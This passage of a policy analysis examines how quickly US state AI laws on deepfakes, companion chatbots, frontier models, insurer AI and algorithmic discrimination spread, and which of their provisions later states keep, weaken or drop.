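The vendor framework would probably spread more slowly than the bulletin. Insurance departments license insurers, not software companies, so many states may need new legislation before they can require vendors to register. If the framework does need legislation and spreads as fast as the NAIC's moderately successful models, at 8 to 9 percent a year, about four states would adopt it in the first year and about 18 within five years.

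## How fast are state AI laws spreading, and which kinds spread fastest?

Legislatures can move faster than insurance commissioners on some subjects. At the start of 2025, 18 states had no law against sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos made with AI), and 14 of them passed one that year. After the first two states passed companion-chatbot laws, ten of the other 48 followed in 2026. One more state passed a frontier model law that year, and no other state has passed an algorithmic discrimination law as broad as Colorado's 2024 law.

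### How many AI laws there are

Brennen, who directs a technology policy centre at New York University, counted 159 AI laws in 46 states for 2025. By 1 July 2026, 29 states had enacted 109 AI laws that year, compared with 121 laws in 39 states by the same date in 2025. The number of laws fell by 10 percent and the number of states by 26 percent.

The number of states fell partly because some legislatures had no regular session in 2026. Three of these, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota, had passed a law on fake election content by June 2025, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen's *Tracker*. They account for three of the ten missing states, and Texas, which also did not meet, may be a fourth. Brennen suggests that federal efforts to block state AI laws may have discouraged some legislatures, but those efforts could explain at most the other six or seven states.

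States will probably enact slightly fewer AI laws in 2026 than in 2025. They added 38 in the second half of 2025, and another 38 in the second half of 2026 would bring that year's total to 147. The number of states with a new AI law in 2026 is very unlikely to exceed 39, because only 10 of the 21 states without one on 1 July still had a legislature in session. California was no longer among the 21 by September, when its governor signed bills on chatbots and independent audits (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*).

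Most state AI bills fail. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* lists 635 AI bills and 99 laws for 2024, a pass rate of 16 percent, and 1,208 bills and 145 laws for 2025, or 12 percent. The number of bills nearly doubled, while the number of laws rose by less than half. MultiState, which tracks legislation for clients, estimates that on average under 15 percent of state bills on all subjects pass, so AI bills pass about as often as other bills. By 20 March 2026, legislators in 44 states and Washington, D.C., had introduced more than 800 AI bills, according to the Free State Foundation's *State Lawmakers Are Not Waiting for Washington to Regulate AI* (2026).

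Counts of state AI laws differ because organizations define an AI law differently. MultiState includes study committees, budget items, self-driving cars and facial recognition. Brennen counts the 37 data centre laws from 2025 separately. *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here's What States Are Actually Doing* (Jamison and Palacios Figueroa, 2026) gives a much lower figure.

| Count for 2025 | Bills | Laws | States with a new law |
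|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen | not given | 159 | 46 |
| MultiState | 1,208 | 145 | not given |
| Jamison and Palacios Figueroa | more than 1,000 | about 100 | 38 |

Counts also grow after legislative sessions end. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) listed 136 laws on 21 November 2025, nine fewer than the firm lists now. A forecasting question therefore has to specify whose count it uses and the date of that count.

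The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* found that 81 percent of the AI laws enacted in 2025 put no mandate on private AI companies, and that only 26 regulated them directly. Dividing those 26 laws by MultiState's count of bills gives a pass rate of about 2 percent, which is a better starting point than 12 percent for forecasting whether a bill that would put duties on AI developers will pass. This rate is rough, because some of the bills that failed would not have regulated companies.

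A bill's prospects improve once one chamber has passed it. In August 2026, the Future of Privacy Forum's list of chatbot bills that had passed a chamber showed 11 states that had enacted one during the year and five (Arizona, Maryland, Maine, Oklahoma and Utah) where every such bill had died or been vetoed. That is a success rate of 69 percent for states, compared with 14 percent or less for a chatbot bill picked at random. The 69 percent excludes states such as Michigan and Pennsylvania, where a bill had passed one chamber and was still pending in the other.

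### Adoption by kind of law

The next table shows how many states had each kind of law at the end of each calendar year, counting the year of first adoption as year 0. Figures for 2026 are the latest available. A question mark means there is no reliable count for that year, and a dash means the year has not happened yet.

| Kind of law (first adopted) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
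| Sexual deepfakes (2019) | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | 32 | 46 | ? |
| Election deepfakes (2019) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 21 | 27 | 32 |
| Broad algorithmic discrimination (2024) | 1 | 1 | 1, much reduced | – | – | – | – | – |
| Companion chatbots (2025) | 2 | 12 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Frontier models (2025) | 2 | 3 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Algorithmic pricing (2025) | 1 | at least 3 | – | – | – | – | – | – |

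The sexual deepfake figures come from Ballotpedia's *State of Deepfake Legislation 2025 Mid-Year Report* (2025) and *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019*. The election row uses the enactment dates that Public Citizen lists up to 15 June 2026. It excludes Massachusetts after 2024 because the state's law expired in February 2025.

New York enacted its frontier model law on 19 December 2025 (Orrick, *AI Law Center*, 2026), a few months after California. By October 2026 Illinois had become the third state to enact one, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The pricing row starts with New York's 2025 law, which makes companies disclose when an algorithm has used a customer's personal data to set a price. Brennen reports that "several" states acted on AI-driven pricing in 2026 but names only Connecticut and Nebraska.

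Laws on AI in health insurance decisions are missing from the table because the published counts do not list which states acted in which year. Brennen found at least six new ones in the first half of 2026. If each came from a different state that had no such law before, the hazard rate for those six months was at least 12 percent. The main rule in these laws bars insurers from denying coverage based solely on an AI system's output. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Legislation 2026 Legislative Wrap-Up* (2026) describes smaller states taking up health care AI for the first time that year.

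Hazard rates make it possible to compare the kinds of law with one another and with the 5 percent a year that DellaVigna and Kim estimated for state laws in general.

| Kind of law | Hazard rate in the year after the first adoption | Highest yearly hazard rate so far |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | ? | 78% in 2025 (14 of 18) |
| Election deepfakes | 0% in 2020 (0 of 48) | 36% in 2024 (16 of 45) |
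| Companion chatbots | 21% in 2026 (10 of 48) | 21% in 2026 |
| Algorithmic pricing | at least 4% in 2026 (2 of 49) | at least 4% in 2026 |
| Frontier models | 2% in 2026 (1 of 48) | 2% in 2026 |
| Broad algorithmic discrimination | 0% in 2025 (0 of 49) | 0% |

If each state had a 5 percent chance of passing a chatbot law in 2026, independently of the others, the chance of ten or more doing so would be below one in a thousand. Frontier model laws appear to be spreading slowly, but at the same 5 percent rate there would be a 30 percent chance of no more than one new state passing one in a year, so one year of data does not show that they spread more slowly than ordinary laws. The evidence of slower spread is stronger for discrimination laws, because at that rate the chance of no new state passing one in 2025 or 2026 would be under 1 percent.

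California and Texas passed election deepfake laws in 2019, and no other state followed until 2023. Many more did in 2024, the first presidential election year after AI image and voice generators became widely available. A forecast based on the first three years would probably have missed this spread. Breach notification laws had a similar gap before the ChoicePoint scandal, so a slow start for frontier model laws is weak evidence of how they would spread after a serious AI accident.

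Elections seem to affect the timing in later years too. Among states whose legislatures meet every year, 38 percent of those without a law passed one in 2024, 15 percent in 2025 and 22 percent in the first half of 2026, as midterm elections approached. The last two figures reflect laws passed in only four and five states, so the difference between them could be chance.

Public Citizen also lists the bills that failed. Of the 12 states that passed their first election deepfake law in 2025 or 2026, eight had seen a bill fail in an earlier session. Louisiana's governor vetoed two bills in June 2024, and the state enacted a law in June 2026. A failed bill is therefore poor evidence that a state will never adopt a law. It also doesn't help predict which state will adopt one next, because nearly all of the 18 states without a law have also had a bill fail.

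Counts of states with this kind of law differ slightly, even though it is well documented. Public Citizen's dates give 32, MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* (2026) gives 31, and Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections* (2026) reports 29 in effect plus two that courts have permanently blocked.

Sexual deepfake laws were the easiest to pass because every state already had laws against child sexual abuse material, and most had laws against sharing intimate images without consent. Legislators often only had to add a few words. According to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*, Arizona's 2025 change extended the existing offence to "realistic pictorial representations". Some states had criminalized computer-generated child abuse images as early as the 1990s, but Ballotpedia omits those laws because its count starts in 2019. Part of the rush in 2025 may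 therefore have been states updating existing protections. Ballotpedia's subtotals also need care. It reported 33 states with laws covering both child abuse material and intimate images of adults in July 2025, but only 18 in January 2026, although the total had risen from 45 to 46.

Only four states still lacked a law on sexual deepfakes in January 2026, so the hazard rate no longer matters much for these laws. By July, 49 states had at least one deepfake law of some kind (Ryan 2026, *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019*).

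The hazard rate for chatbot laws depends little on how widely they are defined. Tobey and colleagues list ten new states for 2026: Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. A wider definition would add Maine, New Hampshire and Utah to the states that acted in 2025, since Maine requires chatbots to disclose that they are not human and New Hampshire makes their providers liable for endangering children (Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026)). That raises the number of states that had acted before 2026 from two to five, but the hazard rate for 2026 only from 21 to 22 percent.

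The definition matters more for the parties. Republicans ran eight of the 14 states in Brennen's wider count but only four of these ten.

California kept legislating as other states caught up. In September 2026 it amended its chatbot law to require risk assessments and child safety audits, which no other state required, according to Tobey and colleagues.

### Who passes them

Which party controls a state government has had little effect on whether the state passes any AI law. By July 2026, 14 of the 23 states with a Republican trifecta (61 percent) had enacted one that year, compared with 11 of the 16 with a Democratic trifecta (69 percent), so a single state accounts for most of the gap. Among the 11 states where the parties share power, four had enacted one (36 percent). The real difference between these states and those with trifectas is smaller than it looks, because Nevada's legislature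 did not meet that year and Michigan and Pennsylvania were still considering bills. Still, a difference is what one would expect if a bill needs allies in both chambers and the governor's office.

*Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the Brookings Institution think tank, found that Democratic-leaning states with young populations and rich states with Democratic governors introduced the most AI bills. California, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey, New York and Washington fit both descriptions. Republican-leaning states, and states with older populations and low incomes, introduced fewer.

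*Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on which bills pass, found almost the opposite. Rich states and states with highly educated workforces had more failed bills and higher failure rates. A weak business environment was the condition most strongly linked to bills not passing, and the researchers suggest that such states lack experts who could testify and help with drafting. Being a rich state with a Democratic-leaning electorate was also linked to bills not passing, perhaps because powerful technology companies there resist regulation. These explanations are guesses, and the researchers present several of them that way.

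Multiple bills on the same subject explain some of the contrast between introducing and passing. If legislators in a large state introduce ten bills on one subject and pass one, the state's passage rate is 10%, while a small state that introduces one bill and passes it has a rate of 100%. Both states have adopted the rule, so a forecaster interested in adoption should count states rather than bills.

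The method also limits what the two analyses can show. Qualitative comparative analysis sorts states by whether they have certain traits, then looks for combinations of traits shared by states with the same outcome. It does not estimate probabilities. The second study used six traits, which can combine in 64 ways, more than there are states.

Its data are also thin, covering 386 bills up to 20 October 2025, less than a third of the number MultiState found for 2025 alone. In an earlier analysis of 2025 bills, the researchers found that none of the proposed bans on nonconsensual intimate images and child abuse material had become law, whereas Ballotpedia counted 42 new laws on sexual deepfakes by 10 July of that year. The low pass rate they found for bills that protect individuals is probably a result of which bills they collected.

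The 39 percent passage rate for "responsible governance" bills (44 of 114) is more plausible. These bills mostly set up structures to oversee AI in government, and few people object to rules for how a state agency manages its own software. By comparison, 15.5 percent of transparency bills passed.

Ballotpedia's counts show sponsorship more clearly, but only for deepfake bills. The table covers bills introduced in 2025 or carried over from 2024, and counts laws enacted by 10 July 2025.

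| Sponsors | Bills | Laws | Share enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats only | 141 | 15 | 11% |
| Republicans only | 88 | 14 | 16% |
| Both parties | 106 | 30 | 28% |

Bills with sponsors from both parties passed about twice as often as other bills. Legislators may choose to sponsor bills they expect to pass, so adding a sponsor from the other party would not necessarily double a bill's chances.

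By the same source, roughly 29 percent of deepfake bills became law in Republican trifecta states, 18 percent in divided states and 10 percent in Democratic trifecta states. The Brookings work on introductions would suggest the opposite order. The Democratic rate is lower partly because some Democratic states, including California, were still legislating in July, and New York legislators had introduced 34 separate deepfake bills. The parties are closer in total deepfake laws since 2019, with 80 from Republican trifectas and 69 from Democratic ones.

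All of these findings rest on few adoptions. Only 12 states have companion-chatbot laws, and only three, all under Democratic control, have frontier model laws. Mallinson and Jansa's estimates became stable only after about 20 adoptions. Among AI laws, only the two deepfake types have passed that point, and they are the types that least resemble a rule on AI companies.

### Why child safety crosses party lines and discrimination law does not

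The simplest explanation is who has to comply. A sexual deepfake law punishes people who make or share an image, and a companion-chatbot law binds the firms that run one kind of product. A broad discrimination law reaches any employer, lender or landlord that uses software to help make decisions. Epstein Becker Green stresses that most state AI laws hold a business responsible even when it bought the tool from someone else. That gives thousands of companies, with influence in every state capital, a reason to oppose a broad law. CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, accepts that the state proposals address legitimate concerns but objects to broad definitions and expansive liability, which are hard to avoid in a law that covers every sector.

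Each party can also write its own version of a child safety law. Republican-supported chatbot bills are more likely to include strong age verification and parental oversight, according to Brennen, while both parties' bills include disclosure and suicide-prevention rules. Privacy laws spread in much the same way after 2021, with states using one framework while the parties argued over the details. In June 2026, New York's Assembly unanimously passed a bill restricting chatbots that talk to children about mental health (Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026)). However, the parties are passing similar laws in different states more than they are writing them together. Brennen found that sponsors from both parties backed 32 percent of AI laws in 2025 and 31 percent in 2026.

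Denford and colleagues offer another reason, that protecting individuals forces legislators to decide what counts as fair. They give the example of AI in health care decisions, where legislators must balance the interests of insurers and patients. But at least six states may have passed such laws in the first half of 2026, including Republican Iowa and Democratic Washington, even though insurers had reason to resist. Legislators can require a person to review denied claims without defining fairness, but they have to define it to ban discriminatory outcomes, and the parties disagree about the definition.

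A law that requires disclosure is easier to pass, but other states won't necessarily copy it. In 2025 New York passed a law requiring advertisers to disclose synthetic performers. More than a year later, California's legislature sent a similar bill to its governor, and if he signed it, California would be only the second state with such a rule. No grieving parents are campaigning on this issue, and few voters care about it. Chatbot disclosure rules spread as part of child safety bills, so their speed is weak evidence of how fast a disclosure rule would spread on its own.

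Timing may instead explain why the discrimination laws stalled. Colorado adopted its law in 2024 and spent the next two years arguing over whether to keep it, so other states had no settled version to copy. With only one adopter, we can't tell whether the subject itself or the dispute over Colorado's law kept other states from following.

Narrower rules against AI discrimination have kept advancing. Epstein Becker Green reports that in 2026 states went beyond requiring employers to disclose that they use AI in hiring and began to require audits and proof that the tools do not produce discriminatory outcomes. California's legislature passed a bill that would make developers of clinical AI look for biased effects and reduce them. The forecast probability that a second state will pass a broad law like Colorado's original should be well below the 5 percent per state that ordinary laws would suggest.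 A question that also accepts laws limited to hiring needs a separate, higher estimate.

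## Which parts of early rules are copied, and which are dropped?

States seldom copy an AI law whole. They reuse definitions and simple duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, and rewrite or drop much of the rest. Colorado made similar cuts to its own law in 2026, when it replaced its broad 2024 act on algorithmic discrimination with one that still requires notices but no longer requires companies to guard against discrimination. Later laws can also add duties, as Illinois did when it took most of its frontier model rules from California and New York and added yearly outside audits. A forecast of what the next state will require therefore needs a separate estimate for each part of the law.

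### Finding copied wording

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a study by the American Civil Liberties Union and Brown University, searched 1,804 AI bills for text copied from three model bills. The 1,564 state bills and 240 bills in Congress were introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025. One model bill reportedly came from Workday, a large human resources company. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, an advocacy group, released another in December 2023, and the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC) finished the third in August 2024.

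Their program splits each text into sentences and ignores any with fewer than ten words. For each remaining sentence in the model bill, it finds the closest passage in the other bill and counts the characters it must delete and insert to turn one into the other. The score is 100 percent minus those edits as a share of the two passages' combined length. Suppose a legislator replaces a ten-letter word in a 100-character sentence with an unrelated ten-letter word. That takes ten deletions and ten insertions, or 20 edits against a combined length of 200 characters, so the score is 90 percent. The researchers counted 80 percent or more as a match and called a bill "highly similar" to a model if at least ten of the model's sentences matched.

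| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 (to mid-April) | Where the similar bills appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | Congress 5, Illinois 2, Massachusetts 2, New York 2, Washington 1 |
| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | Illinois 3, California 2, New York, Oklahoma, Rhode Island and Washington 1 each |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | Indiana, North Carolina, Texas and Utah 1 each |

The 25 matches are at most 1.4 percent of the bills. The method seems to work, because it largely reproduced the findings of a 2024 investigation by the news site The Record, which found Workday's wording in six state bills. It also found an Oklahoma bill that the journalists had not listed, but a Connecticut bill on their list fell short of the threshold.

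Pham and colleagues suggest that press coverage and opposition from advocates may have contributed to the fall in Workday matches from five to one. Chance could also explain it. If each of the six matches had been equally likely to come in either year, 2025 would have had one or none about 11 percent of the time. The 2025 data also cover less than four months, which could make the count lower.

Matching text does not show who copied whom. Four bills from 2023 resemble the Lawyers' Committee's model, which the group released only that December. The study used only the latest version of each bill, so some may have gained the wording through later amendments. But the model's drafters may equally have borrowed from those bills, or both may be based on an older text.

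The score is also a poor measure of legal effect. Changing "shall" to "may" in a 100-character sentence turns a duty into an option, and the sentence still scores 97 percent. A redrafted sentence that keeps the duty may score below 80 percent. Text matching is therefore good for finding related bills, but somebody has to read them to see which duties remain. The AI Civil Rights Act, introduced in Congress in September 2024, follows the Lawyers' Committee's model almost sentence by sentence, but its sponsors left out the title on data security.

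### Copying within states and between them

Most of the wording that US state AI bills repeat comes from other bills in the same state. In the doctoral dissertation *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty* (2025), Kim compared the full texts of more than 600 state AI bills from 2017 to 2025. Legislators often reintroduced a bill in a later session or introduced the same text more than once in a single session. Bills in different states tended to share rhetoric, but reuse of text from another state's earlier session was limited. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation* (2026), a conference summary covering the same years and a similar number of bills, reports that states mostly copy definitions from one another.

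A count of similar bills will exaggerate diffusion unless it excludes matches within a state. New York alone introduced 176 of the bills in the study by Pham and colleagues, and repeated introductions there would look like diffusion.

Both data sets end in 2025, before the wave of chatbot laws, and consist mostly of bills that never passed. Copying can be much more common for a popular subject with an active sponsor, as suggested by the six chatbot bills that resembled Oregon's in early 2026 and by Idaho's act, which closely follows Nebraska's.

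In a 2019 paper on "copy and paste" lawmaking, Joshua Jansa, Eric Hansen and Virginia Gray compared the wording of state laws as they spread and found that legislatures with less staff, pay and time in session borrowed more of their text. Idaho's part-time legislature fits this finding, as does California's full-time one, which writes its own chatbot rules and keeps amending them. Two examples are too few to test the finding, but a forecaster can reasonably expect closer copies from legislatures with fewer resources.

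Non-binding documents show far more copying than bills do. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) compares the advice on AI in schools from the education departments of 35 states and Puerto Rico. Wyoming's document uses a template from the non-profit initiative TeachAI word for word, and West Virginia and Utah adapted the same template. The paper counts 6,239 ten-word phrases that state documents share with TeachAI's, but these phrases overlap, so a single copied sentence of 30 words adds 21 to the count. The paper also uses a language model to compare sentences by meaning, and finds 88 shared sentences that are nearly identical.

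Counting citations would have missed much of the copying. The documents cite other states 61 times, but a state took something specific in only eight of those cases, as when Wisconsin labelled material "borrowed from" Washington. The other 53 citations point readers to another state's work. Publishing early helped a state get cited but did not guarantee it. Oregon published first and became one of the most cited, while only four states cited California, which published a month later.

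In their school documents, states agreed much more on what schools should worry about than on who should do the work or pay for it. Ninety-seven percent of the documents cover data privacy, where states could draw on federal student-privacy law, but only 56 percent give a timeline or roadmap and 47 percent discuss funding.

Insurance commissioners issued the NAIC's AI bulletin with little or no material change. Officials can probably copy guidance more freely than bills because no legislative committee has to vote on the words, and companies have less reason to fight a text that creates no new duties. A forecaster can assume that most adopters of a model bulletin will keep most of its text, but that assumption would be wrong for a model bill.

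### When the duties change

Political scientists call it "reinvention" when a state changes a policy as it adopts it, and the change does not always weaken the rule. In 1991 Henry Glick and Scott Hays published a study of living wills, documents in which people refuse life-prolonging treatment in advance. California passed the first living-will law in 1976, and it was restrictive. It bound doctors to a patient's instructions only if the patient signed them at least 14 days after learning that an illness was terminal. Later laws tended to make living wills easier to use, and some early adopters amended their own. States dropped the parts of the first law that had proved awkward, which in that case benefited patients.

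Removing the awkward parts of an AI law usually benefits the companies that have to comply. The next table tracks the main duties across four groups of laws.

| From the early law to the later one | Kept | Weakened | Dropped or left out | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination: Colorado 2024 to Colorado 2026 | Notice before a decision; correction of wrong data; information from developers | Human review; reasons for an adverse decision | Duty of reasonable care; risk programmes; impact assessments; reports of discrimination to the attorney general | 60 days to fix a violation; rules for dividing fault |
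| Chatbots: California and New York to the 2026 laws | Warning that the chatbot is not human; self-harm protocols | No clear case | Private lawsuits, in some states' bills | Age verification and parental oversight, mainly in Republican bills; risk assessments and audits in California |
| Frontier models: California and New York to Illinois | Safety frameworks; incident reports; whistleblower protection | No clear case | No major duty | Yearly outside audits |
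| Frontier models: California and New York to Connecticut | Whistleblower protection | No clear case | Frameworks, risk assessments and incident reports | None |
| Health insurers: California to Texas | Human decision on denials; inspection by the regulator | No clear case | Detailed conditions on data and fairness | None |

### Colorado replaces its own law

Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people in eight areas, including jobs, housing, loans, health care and legal services. Developers and deployers (the companies that used the systems) had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also had to run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact at least once a year. A company had to tell the attorney general within 90 days of learning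 that its system had discriminated.

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's 2024 AI act with reservations and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to National Law Review. Legislators spent two years trying, and Polis signed a replacement in May 2026. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court had temporarily blocked enforcement of the original by then. The 2024 act was not due to take effect until 30 June, so legislators dropped its impact assessments before they could see whether the assessments reduced discrimination.

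The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) keeps the parts that consumers would notice. A deployer must tell people when software will materially influence an important decision about them, although a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the software's role in it. The person can ask for wrong data to be corrected and for a human to reconsider the decision. Developers still have to tell deployers what a system is for, what kinds of data it was trained on and where it should not be used.

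Some of these rights are weaker in the new act. The 2024 act required companies to give the principal reasons for an adverse decision, while the new act requires a plain description of the decision and of what the software did. The 2024 act required human review on appeal wherever it was "technically feasible", unless an appeal was against the consumer's interest, for example because of delay. The new act requires it only where it is "commercially reasonable", so a company can argue that review costs too much. But the new act is stricter about what counts as human review. The reviewer must have training and the power to override the decision, must consider the relevant evidence and must not simply defer to the software.

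The 2024 and 2026 acts both use "consequential decision", "developer" and "deployer", but "algorithmic discrimination", the central concept of the 2024 act, does not appear in the 2026 act. The list of exemptions was copied most literally. The 2026 act begins its exclusions with 14 technologies, from anti-malware to web hosting, all of which were on the 2024 list. The exemption also became stronger. The 2024 act still covered a listed tool if it made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. The 2026 list has no such exception, although it exempts spreadsheets only if a human analyses them.

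The 2024 act required companies to tell consumers when they were interacting with an AI system, unless this was obvious. The replacement also drops this requirement, although Colorado's separate chatbot law partly covers it.

Colorado's 2024 act already barred private lawsuits under it, and the 2026 act keeps that bar, so only the attorney general can enforce either version. People can still sue under the state's existing anti-discrimination laws, and the 2026 act sets out how courts should divide fault between developer and deployer in those cases. It also voids some contract terms that make one company cover another's liability for discrimination. Holland & Knight (2026) thinks this change should prompt companies to review their contracts with AI vendors immediately.

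Enforcement will start small. The legislature gave the state's law department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 40% of one full-time job.

Lawyers disagree about how far Colorado retreated. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the new act as narrower, while PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) reports that another law firm, Mintz, considers it broader in two respects. Mintz is right that the new act covers more kinds of technology, because software that scores or ranks people from their personal data can now be covered whether or not it is AI. Mintz's claim that the new test of influence is also broader is harder to support. The 2024 act required only that an output help with a decision and be capable of changing the outcome, whereas the new act requires that the output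 affect the outcome.

### The bills that resembled Colorado's

Colorado's 2024 act closely resembled a Connecticut bill, SB 2. Connecticut's Senate passed SB 2 in 2024 and 2025, but the House never voted on it. Virginia's privacy law also grew out of another state's failed bill. Virginia's legislature passed its own version of Colorado's approach in early 2025, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it.

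Texas's first draft required reasonable care and impact assessments. The law it enacted in June 2025 instead bans developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and intent is much harder to prove than a discriminatory effect. The law gives companies 60 days to fix a violation, the same period Colorado chose a year later. That may be coincidence, but a forecaster looking for the likely compromise could have found it in Texas before Colorado's legislators reached theirs.

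Connecticut eventually gave up on a single comprehensive law and in May 2026 enacted a 39-section package, *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). Its subjects include companion chatbots, automated hiring tools, social media, data showing where content came from, and notices of AI-related layoffs, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* (2026). The act also orders a plan for a regulatory sandbox, in which companies can test products under lighter rules. Utah, Texas and Delaware already have sandbox programmes (Holland & Knight, 2026). Morrison Foerster (2026) contrasts the act's targeted approach with a comprehensive regime. Most provisions leave enforcement to the attorney general alone (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026).

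Connecticut spent years on a broad AI bill, then assembled a law from parts that had worked politically elsewhere. A forecasting question on whether Connecticut would adopt "a Colorado-style law" would have resolved no, while separate questions on chatbots, hiring tools and whistleblowers would all have resolved yes.

### Chatbot laws keep the warnings and argue about age

Most of the chatbot laws of 2026 repeat the warnings and self-harm rules of California and New York, along with limits on sexual content involving minors. Connecticut's version requires operators to detect when users express thoughts of self-harm, respond, and prevent outputs that encourage self-harm (Hunton, 2026). They must also disclose that the user is interacting with AI if someone could reasonably mistake the chatbot for a human.

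That condition follows California's approach, while New York requires the notice whether or not anyone would be fooled. A forecasting question about "a law that requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI" should specify whether a law that requires disclosure only under such a condition counts.

States disagree over what to add to the early laws, which does not fit the usual picture of states trimming a strict original. Republican-backed bills tend to add age checks and parental oversight, while California added risk assessments and audits in September 2026.

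Some later rules copy the right of private individuals to sue. California's 2025 law lets people injured by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and Oregon copied both the right to sue and the amount. New York and some of the later bills leave enforcement to the attorney general.

### Frontier model laws, with and without audits

Illinois enacted its frontier model law in July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) says the act follows California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act in significant part. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds all three laws very similar in scope and substance, except on audits.

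Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) combines California's definition of "catastrophic risk" with New York's stricter deadline for reporting serious safety incidents. The definition repeats California's almost word for word, including the thresholds of 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in damage. Developers must report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, as in New York, while California allows 15 days. They must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks and release a report with each new model. The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

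The act adds a yearly independent audit, which has "no analog in California or New York law" (Latham & Watkins, 2026). The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the act, including by following its own published safety framework, but does not certify that a model is safe. A developer can satisfy the act by following a federal rule instead, but only if that rule requires equivalent audits.

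California and New York both dropped audit requirements before Illinois adopted one. California's legislature included a yearly audit in SB 1047, a broader frontier AI bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, but left it out of the law he signed a year later. New York initially passed a measure similar to Illinois's, according to *Show Your Work* (2026) from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, but its final law has no audit duty. Because provisions dropped in one state can reappear in another, forecasters should check vetoed bills and early drafts as well as enacted laws.

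Illinois will not require audits or safety frameworks until January 2028, so any state that copies the audit requirement in 2027 will do so before anyone can know whether the audits work.

Connecticut copied only the whistleblower protections. According to Holland & Knight, frontier developers must set up anonymous reporting channels for employees, investigate reports of catastrophic risk, act on any danger they find, and update both the whistleblower and the company's directors. They also cannot retaliate against whistleblowers. These protections may have been the easiest part to copy on their own because they don't require an agency to read technical reports.

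### Health insurers and the human reviewer

California's 2024 law on health insurers, SB 1120, allows only licensed health professionals to decide whether treatment is medically necessary. Any AI an insurer uses in the process must consider the patient's own medical history, not only group data, and apply its criteria fairly. The regulator can inspect the software.

Texas passed a much shorter rule in 2025. It bars an automated system from making a denial "wholly or partly" but allows its use for administrative support and fraud detection. It also lets the insurance commissioner inspect the software at any time. The rule drops the long list of conditions on data and fairness but keeps the human decision and the inspection.

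Other states have passed looser versions that forbid insurers from relying *solely* on AI. An insurer could comply by having a person approve the software's recommendation, which the Texas rule appears to forbid. Because "solely" and "partly" differ by only a few letters, a text-matching program would probably treat the two rules as the same. Brennen's count of new insurer laws in 2026 does not separate strict versions from loose ones, but a forecasting question should.

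Regulatory inspection was probably kept here because insurance departments already examine insurers. Looking at one more kind of record requires no new agency and little new authority.

### Do notices survive while audits disappear?

Only Colorado mostly fits the simplest summary of these laws, which is that lawmakers keep notices, definitions and human review but drop impact assessments, audits, duties of care and private lawsuits. Even there, the summary needs qualifying.

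The strongest evidence that early provisions are kept is for notices and human review. Colorado kept both in a weaker form, chatbot laws keep the warning, and Texas kept the human decision on insurance denials. The evidence for definitions is less certain. Illinois copied California's, and according to the conference summary, definitions make up most of what states copy from one another, but Colorado abandoned its central definition.

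The evidence about what disappears is much thinner:

- **Duty of care.** Only the Colorado group began with a broad one. Colorado repealed it, and the similar bills in Virginia, Connecticut and Texas failed or lost it.
- **Impact assessments.** Colorado dropped them. Illinois kept risk assessments for frontier models and California added them for chatbots, while Connecticut left them out.
- **Audits.** Illinois and California both added them. Colorado's 2024 act never required an outside audit, so it could not drop one.
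- **Private lawsuits.** Only the chatbot laws test this, with mixed results. Colorado barred them from the start, and Illinois leaves enforcement of its frontier law to the attorney general.

The number of companies a law covers helps explain why broad discrimination laws stall, and it may also determine which duties survive. Illinois's audits apply to a handful of developers with revenue above $500 million, and California's chatbot audits apply to operators in one industry, whereas Colorado's impact assessments would have applied across the economy. If this explanation is right, audits and assessments are likely to survive in narrow laws and disappear from broad ones.

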